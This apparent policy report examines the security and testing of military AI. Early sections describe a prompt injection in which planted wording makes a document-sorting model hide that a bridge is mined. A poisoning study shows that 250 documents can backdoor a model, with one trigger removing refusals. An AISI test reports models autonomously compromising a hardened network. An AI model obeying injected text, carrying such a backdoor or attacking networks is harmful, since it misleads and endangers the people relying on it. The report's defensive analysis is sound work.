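A laboratory's software supply chain is the code libraries, tools and ready-made models it takes from others. A corrupted mapping library that shifted every coordinate by 200 metres could send a strike into the wrong street, even if the targeting model worked perfectly. Some model files can also carry code that runs when a computer opens them, so just loading a free model can infect a network. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that in July 2026 an AI model breached Hugging Face, a website where many developers download models and data sets. An altered file on such a site could reach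 every laboratory that downloads it.

The inputs to a deployed system are the hardest to protect because the enemy supplies some of them. If analysts use a language model to sort captured documents, the enemy can leave behind a file with wording that the model treats as an instruction, perhaps to omit any mention of a certain bridge. Planners might then send a convoy across the bridge without learning that the documents said it was mined. The best protection is to let analysts open the original documents easily and to keep the software from acting on what it reads.

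### The poisoning experiment

Developers used to take some comfort from the size of training sets. If an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, poisoning a large model takes an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

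They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. To separate the effects of model size and data quantity, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

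The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor. The team measured it by comparing the perplexity of answers with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how improbable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the attack. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion:

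420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The fine-tuning experiments are more worrying for a military buyer, because the backdoor removed a safeguard. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned version.

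The study does not show that anyone could plant a backdoor in a commercial product this way. The backdoors were simple, and a more complicated one, such as one that makes an agent misbehave only during a particular kind of operation, might need more documents. The researchers did not give their pretrained models the realistic later training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe. That training may weaken a backdoor, but earlier studies are inconclusive. The researchers also inserted the documents directly, while a real attacker would have to get them past a company's data filters. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, though the trend across the four sizes gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

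### What a ministry should conclude

An enemy that wrote only a tiny share of the public web might still have poisoned a model trained on it, so a defence ministry that adapts such a model cannot dismiss the risk. Ordinary testing cannot rule out poisoning, because a poisoned system could pass 2,995 trials without a failure if none of the questions contained the trigger. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a computer testing a million a second would need about four years to try them all. Researchers have better methods than guessing, but none is guaranteed to work.

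More training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried this on a model they had given a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, the backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 training steps, or roughly 3.6 billion tokens. A ministry that fine-tunes on 100,000 records of 500 tokens each would use less than 2 per cent of that amount, so its fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a backdoor by accident. Checking the model against one from another company may also miss the backdoor, because both companies may have collected the same poisoned web pages.

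The ministry can do much more about the data it adds itself. Suppose an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned items among 100,000 fine-tuning records. Reviewers who read about 1,200 randomly chosen records have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned item, and at two minutes a record this takes 40 hours. If the 250 items were instead among 260 million web documents, about what a 13-billion-parameter model would train on if each document had 1,000 tokens, the reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million documents, which is more than 50 years' work for one person. In both cases they must also recognise a poisoned item, which is easy if it is gibberish but hard if it is a plausible false report.

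### Provenance as a security measure

Nobody can read the whole training set, so developers need to know where it came from. Provenance records show the source of each piece of data, who has held it and what they changed. A team can also compute a digital fingerprint for every file it accepts, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The team can then check the fingerprint again before training. A digital signature shows who approved the file.

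Recording which data went into each model helps most after something goes wrong. If a supplier of drone images admits that an intruder had access to its servers in March, a team with good records can find every model that used images from that month and withdraw or retrain it. Without those records, the team has to distrust all its models because it can't tell which ones are affected.

Data can be poisoned even when the record of it is perfect. A fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed since it was recorded, but not whether it had already been tampered with. Even reputable sources are vulnerable. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia.

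In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommended provenance tracking and digital signatures in joint guidance on AI data security. The guidance is sound, but it is voluntary and was not written specifically for armed forces. In *Bytes and Battles*, Afina and Grand-Clément (2024) found the same gap at the UN, where none of the data governance initiatives they reviewed focused on military AI. The states at the A Coruña summit did address military data, but promised only to "strengthen measures" to protect it.

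### How hard weights should be to steal

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a report on protecting model weights that gave companies and governments a common vocabulary. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. The report defines five security levels according to the attacker each should withstand.

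| Level | Attacker the laboratory should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals who make a moderate effort or do not choose a particular target |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A model that helps choose targets would obviously interest foreign intelligence services, so a laboratory that holds one should aim for level 4 or 5. Few companies appear to have reached those levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3, and that a few might have started on level 4. This is one person's guess, since companies do not publish such ratings. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a voluntary proposal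 published in May 2026, turns level 5 into requirements for data centres.

Limiting outgoing network traffic protects large commercial models much better than small military ones. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief would need 18 days to copy it, during which somebody may notice. A vision model with 50 million parameters, small enough to fit on a drone, could be copied in 80 seconds. Laboratories with small models therefore have to prevent the first unauthorised copy, for example by requiring two people to approve any export of weights and by keeping the decryption keys in separate hardware.

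Attackers can imitate a model without stealing its files by training another model on its answers. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from an industry body, warns that such "adversarial distillation" is increasing. It is easier to prevent on a classified network, where every user is identified and has limited reasons to query the model.

### The December 2026 network test

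AI is also making cyberattacks cheaper and attackers more capable. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier test networks, nobody had planted a weakness for the models to find.

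Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, describes a test in which models started on a computer with access to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended network until April.

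*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the test conditions helped the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team to respond to alarms. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that such tests should include active defenders, and a good team might well have stopped some of these attacks.

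AISI adds that few organisations still run a small network entirely on their own premises. Military laboratories are more likely to do so, so the test is more relevant to them. If a laboratory's network also has no outside connection, an attacker must first get in through a bribed employee, an infected update or a contractor's laptop. The test suggests that careful network design will not stop the attacker for long after that unless somebody is monitoring the network. An attack of median length that began at 6 pm on a Friday would be over by 9:30 the next morning, so the laboratory needs people on duty all weekend.

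The low cost of an attack matters most for small suppliers. At $168 a run, an attacker could try 100 small suppliers for less than $17,000, and needs only one with the right files. OpenAI's safeguards may prevent customers from using Astra this way, but suppliers should not rely on them. When the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin reports that a cheap piece of additional software then closed the gap. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Those attacks used already known weaknesses, so many suppliers would gain most from installing patches promptly.

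### What American law now requires

The American defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025, sets unusually detailed security requirements for military AI. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover tampering, data leaks, malicious prompts, theft through a model's answers and supply chain attacks throughout a system's life cycle. The department also had to report to Congress by 31 August on its practices and their gaps.

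US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, including weights, source code, training data and evaluation software. The framework must deal with disloyal insiders, data poisoning and theft. Its strictest requirements should protect AI about as well as the government protects its own national security systems, and that protection resembles RAND's upper levels. The Pentagon must then add the requirements to its purchasing rules, so a contractor that ignores them could lose business.

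Section 1513 has two weaknesses. Congress set a deadline for a progress report but not for the framework itself. It also told officials to weigh security against any slowing of AI development, which gives contractors an argument against every expensive measure. Public sources do not make clear whether the Pentagon has finished the policy or the framework.

Section 1532 of the act prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI from certain countries and companies, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This removes one plausible route of attack for a hostile government, but country of origin is only a rough guide to what went into a model, since an American model may have been trained on web pages that the same government poisoned.

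### Which duties an auditor can check

Section 1513 is also to become part of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Under that programme, contractors must show that they meet security standards, and outside assessors check many of the contractors that handle sensitive information. Assessors could verify some AI duties quite well.

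| Duty | What an auditor can check | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned suppliers | An inventory of every model and its origin | A permitted product that its maker built on a banned model |
| Protect weights | Who can read or copy the files, and whether the logs match | An intruder who altered the logs |
| Track data | Whether staff can trace 100 randomly chosen records to their source | A source that was dishonest from the start |
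| Report incidents | Whether the contractor reported known incidents on time | Incidents that nobody noticed |

Other duties are closer to aspirations. Section 1512 calls for standards to ensure the "integrity and resilience" of AI systems against corruption, but no inspection can establish that a model has no backdoor. The Pentagon could make part of this duty checkable by setting a test, such as restoring the last approved version of a model within four hours of discovering an attack. Section 1513 requires security "proportional" to the risk, which is also a matter of judgement until officials assign each system a level.

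Even a demanding certificate would cover the contractor's precautions rather than the model. A contractor could pass every check and still host a model that an attacker had poisoned before the contractor downloaded it.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Laboratories have good security reasons to keep outsiders away, since every evaluator with access to the weights is another person an enemy could bribe or impersonate. But a laboratory that admits no outsiders depends on its own staff to find its mistakes, and the customer may know little about what it has bought. Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions* makes this criticism of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to the US Army. Licensing the system is convenient, but it gives the Army less reason to develop the skills to understand the system's risks.

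Souly and colleagues argued that publishing their results would help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can inspect the data and the model after an attacker has chosen the poison. They still withheld their code and data. Their argument is a good one for publishing general methods, but not for describing a flaw in a fielded system.

Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works, and keep only the key secret. A ministry can apply this to its security rules. It has to keep a model's weights secret, like the key, but it can publish how it tracks data, who must approve a copy of the weights and how many incidents it had last year, because a sound approval rule still works after an enemy has read it.

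Embedded evaluators, like METR's staff at Anthropic, can test a model on the laboratory's own computers, under the same logging as its employees, and take away their results but not the weights. Unless the security plan provides for this, a contractor could satisfy Section 1513 by barring all outsiders, and then cite the security rules to refuse an inspector who asks to see the model.

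## Targeting systems in Gaza and what tests would have had to show

Most of the public argument about Lavender and the Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems linked to the war in Gaza, relies on leaks and official statements because outsiders cannot inspect the systems.

### What journalists reported

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender. Unnamed intelligence officers alleged that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, marked as many as 37,000 people, and was "90% accurate". Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts.

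The most serious allegations concern how the military acted on Lavender's lists. According to the extract published by Longreads (2024), officers had general approval to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said he would spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to The Conversation, the investigation also described a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to his family.

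The sources also described how many bystanders the army allowed an attack to kill. A summary carried by the news aggregator Nordot puts the limit at 15 or 20 civilians for a low-ranking Hamas member. The copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database alleges that the army authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians to target one commander, and that automated software miscalculated how many non-combatants a strike would harm.

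The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, reportedly proposes buildings and facilities as targets, rather than people. The Israeli military has spoken openly about the system, and in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), it credits the Gospel with finding enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. By then, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in about two months. Critics told OPB that the system was unproven at best.

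### The Israeli account and what remains disputed

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims about Lavender. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF calls Lavender "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and says it is not a list of people whom troops may attack. The IDF says it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. Its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. The IDF rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reports that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information.

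The two accounts overlap more than their language suggests. In both, software combines intelligence about individuals, and a person then decides. They disagree about whether the software predicted who was a fighter and whether the person's check was real. Only records of the analysts' work could show what they did, because a directive shows only what they were supposed to do. Without revealing any source, the IDF could release the median time per decision and the share of names that analysts rejected.

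The claim that decisions took only seconds is best treated as a disputed allegation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a later press report and conclude that the claim was "likely incorrect". In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. But Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, still repeat the 20-second figure as something soldiers reported.

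Other outsiders have been cautious. White House spokesman John Kirby said in April 2024 that the United States had not verified the report, according to Dawn. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but suggests the army used them more for speed than for accuracy.

Human Rights Watch established one failure by direct inspection. The source code of the military's public evacuation website contained personal information and the surnames of the largest families in each block. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* treats this as a sign of poor data security. The finding does not show how accurate Lavender was, and the military did not answer the detailed questions that the organisation sent in May 2024.

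### Why "90 per cent accurate" says little

Even if the reported accuracy figure is right, it is almost useless unless we know what it measures. In a hypothetical case, with invented numbers that do not describe Lavender, an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. Its software identifies 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks only 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
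|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 27,800 people marked, 9,800 are not fighters:

9,800 / 27,800 ≈ 35 per cent

The supplier could truthfully advertise this software as 90 per cent accurate, because it finds 90 per cent of the fighters. It could also claim almost 99 per cent, because the software classifies 988,200 of the 1,000,000 people correctly, but a program that marked nobody would score 98 per cent by the same measure. Only 65 per cent of the people the software marks are fighters, and that is the figure that matters to the people on the list.

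RUSI describes the Lavender figure as an apparent 10 per cent misidentification rate. If that means one in ten people on the list was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 such people. If it means something else, the number could be much higher or lower.

The share of marks that are wrong also depends on how many fighters there are. Suppose the army uses the same software to screen the same population a year later, when only 10,000 fighters remain among 1,000,000 people. The software now marks 9,000 fighters and 9,900 others, so more than half its marks are wrong. An approval based on the first month's results would be badly out of date. To keep wrong marks to about 5 per cent of the total even in the original population, the software would have to mark no more than about one civilian in 1,000.

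These calculations assume that the testers know who is a fighter, which is often the hardest part. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting there, and the IDF's statement refers to membership of Hamas's military wing. If developers labelled police clerks as fighters in both the training and test data, the software would score well for marking clerks as fighters. Lawyers should therefore agree on the labels before anyone measures accuracy, and people who have not seen the software's answers should label the test cases.

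The rule of distinction applies to "each attack", as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, so a good average does not excuse a strike on a person the army had no adequate reason to think was a fighter. Additional Protocol I, which Israel has not joined, also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A mark that is wrong 35 per cent of the time leaves much doubt, so it can justify a closer look but not an attack. An honest mistake is not necessarily a breach if the army made a careful check first.

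Marking civilians as fighters also distorts proportionality judgments, because commanders underestimate how many civilians die for each fighter killed. Suppose commanders accept up to ten bystander deaths for each fighter, and each of 100 strikes kills its target and ten bystanders. If 35 of the targets are not fighters, the strikes kill 65 fighters and 1,035 civilians, or about 16 civilians per fighter rather than the ten the commanders believe.

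### Testing the operator along with the software

Armies usually answer this problem by saying that a person reviews every name. The effect of that review can be measured. In the invented example, if analysts reject 80 per cent of the wrong marks and 5 per cent of the right ones, 1,960 civilians and 17,100 fighters stay on the list, and the share of wrong names falls from 35 to about 10 per cent. But if analysts check only that each person is male, and all the fighters and nine-tenths of the wrongly marked people are men, 8,820 civilians stay on the list and about a third of the names are still wrong.

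*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers should count the operator as part of the system. Many designs assume that people will correct the machine's errors, but testers rarely check that they do. Testers also tend to overlook cases where an operator overrules a machine that was right. The paper points out that a model with 95 per cent reliability can do worse in practice than one with 90 per cent if its operators find its errors harder to fix. Over 100 cases, for example, operators might catch one of the first model's five errors but seven of the second model's ten, leaving four errors from the first and three from the second.

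A better model can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 200 correct recommendations has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Laurent Gisel, a senior lawyer at the ICRC, says in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) that fatigue and stress add to the effect of time pressure.

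Some evidence suggests that training helps. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, ten aircraft to identify as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most cases the cadets then received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. They changed them about half as often as 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. The cadets were also more willing to switch when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing). Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

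The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance with two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the cadets may have switched less because they were better at recognising aircraft. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and neither group was tired or making a real decision to kill. The researchers also varied the "extensive testing" label independently of whether the advice was correct, so the label was no guide to accuracy. The cadets' greater trust in the label is sensible if such labels are accurate, but it also shows how a supplier's exaggerated claim could mislead a well-trained officer.

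Interface design affects whether the officer has a chance to notice. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit for developers and armed forces from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark, draws on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 specialists. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand what a system will do, to decide in good time, and to act in a way that affects its use. The toolkit recommends that developers involve users in designing the interface and give them ways to see when the system is failing. It recommends that testers then verify that users have the information they need for a lawful decision and the power to act on it. Its other recommendations include independent audits, limits on the overall speed of decisions, and logs of the targeting process.

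These are sensible recommendations, and several would have been relevant to a system like the one +972 described. But they are based on specialists' experience rather than trials of which practices work, and the toolkit's list of practices does not include pass marks. An army could test its interface, find that analysts miss half the errors, and still say it had followed the advice.

A serious test would give the officers who will use the software a full day's quota of names, including some that the testers already know to be right or wrong. Errors would be about as common as in real use, because officers who meet a planted error every few minutes will stay alert. Some sessions should come at the end of a long shift. One group could see only a score, while another sees the evidence behind it, how old that evidence is, and any evidence against it. The testers would count the wrong names that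 each group approves and the right ones it rejects.

Such tests cannot be very large. Helmer and colleagues expect to find tens of participants at best for most systems, while software can run through millions of cases. Decisions by the same officer are also not independent. With *n* decisions in total, *m* per officer and a correlation of ρ between decisions by the same officer, the effective sample is roughly:

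*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 30 officers each judge 35 wrong names, the testers have 1,050 decisions. If decisions by the same officer have a modest correlation of 0.1, the sample provides about as much information as 239 independent decisions. That is enough to distinguish an approval process that catches 80 per cent of errors from one that catches 10 per cent, but not to establish that wrong approvals are extremely rare.

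Testing will become harder as armies adopt AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and remember earlier work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices and found that agents weaken the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that somebody can supervise the system, but an operator may be present and still unable to do so, because the agent may change between sessions and pass tasks to other agents faster than a person can follow. The paper recommends narrower claims about what a system can do, with evidence that expires, but leaves methods for testing supervision to later research.

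### Development failures and command decisions

If the allegations about Lavender are true, better development could have prevented some of the harm, but other harm depended on decisions that no developer controlled.

| Allegation | What developers could have done | What commanders decided |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the people marked were not militants | Check the labels, measure wrong marks and raise the score needed for a mark | Whether to accept that error rate |
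| Officers spent 20 seconds on each name | Test officers at that speed and require them to open the evidence | How many names to process each day, and with how many analysts |
| Software alerted the army when a person came home | Refuse to build the alert, or add a warning about the family | Whether to strike people at home |
| Estimates of civilian harm were inaccurate | Compare estimates with actual counts and display the uncertainty | Whether to attack without a fresh look at the building |
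| A strike on a junior fighter could kill 15 or 20 civilians | Very little | The limit itself |

The second row shows how closely the two are connected. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At 30 minutes each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 50 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in about 46 days. The longer check would have been possible but would have slowed the campaign. Developers can measure how much accuracy an army loses by hurrying, but commanders choose the pace.

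The same choice has arisen in the American war against Iran. Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, with AI helping to generate and rank them. Checking each target for an hour would have required about 43 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians had shrunk from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says the centre's new software cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey rightly object that nobody has independently verified this figure and that faster validation is not necessarily better. They want states to prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law.

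Safeguards against one kind of error can make another more likely. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training people to distrust software might have helped the officers in +972's account, but it would not have saved the airliner. Requiring the crew to resolve any conflict with the system before firing might have helped, if they believed they had time.

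A study published in September 2026 examined which safeguards would have addressed eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025. It found that no single safeguard would suffice and proposed a NATO evaluation standard. The finding is plausible because the errors in Gaza and on the Vincennes were so different, but counterfactual judgements of this kind are weak evidence. Analysts who know how a case ended can easily pick the check that would have caught the fault, whereas a test team beforehand would have had hundreds of possible faults to look for. Analysts also have to assume that people would have obeyed the safeguard. A rule requiring 30 minutes per target would have achieved nothing if officers had signed the form after 20 seconds. Nor can analysts tell from a set of known failures how often a safeguard would have blocked a lawful attack or delayed a warning.

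Researchers could answer part of this with trials. They could rebuild the information available in each case, give it to officers who do not recognise the event, and compare groups with and without the proposed safeguard. The results would be a much better basis for a standard than expert opinion alone, though no exercise can fully reproduce the fear of a crew that believes its ship is under attack.

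In April 2026, *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, from the European policy think tank cep, also called for a common EU or NATO standard and for duties to report AI-related incidents. NATO has already struggled to produce a certification standard, and a new one would not have bound the IDF because Israel is not a member. It could still require suppliers to the alliance to report what share of a system's marks are wrong at a stated base rate, and what share of errors operators catch when working at a stated pace. A commander could then see roughly how many civilians would be on the list before approving its use.
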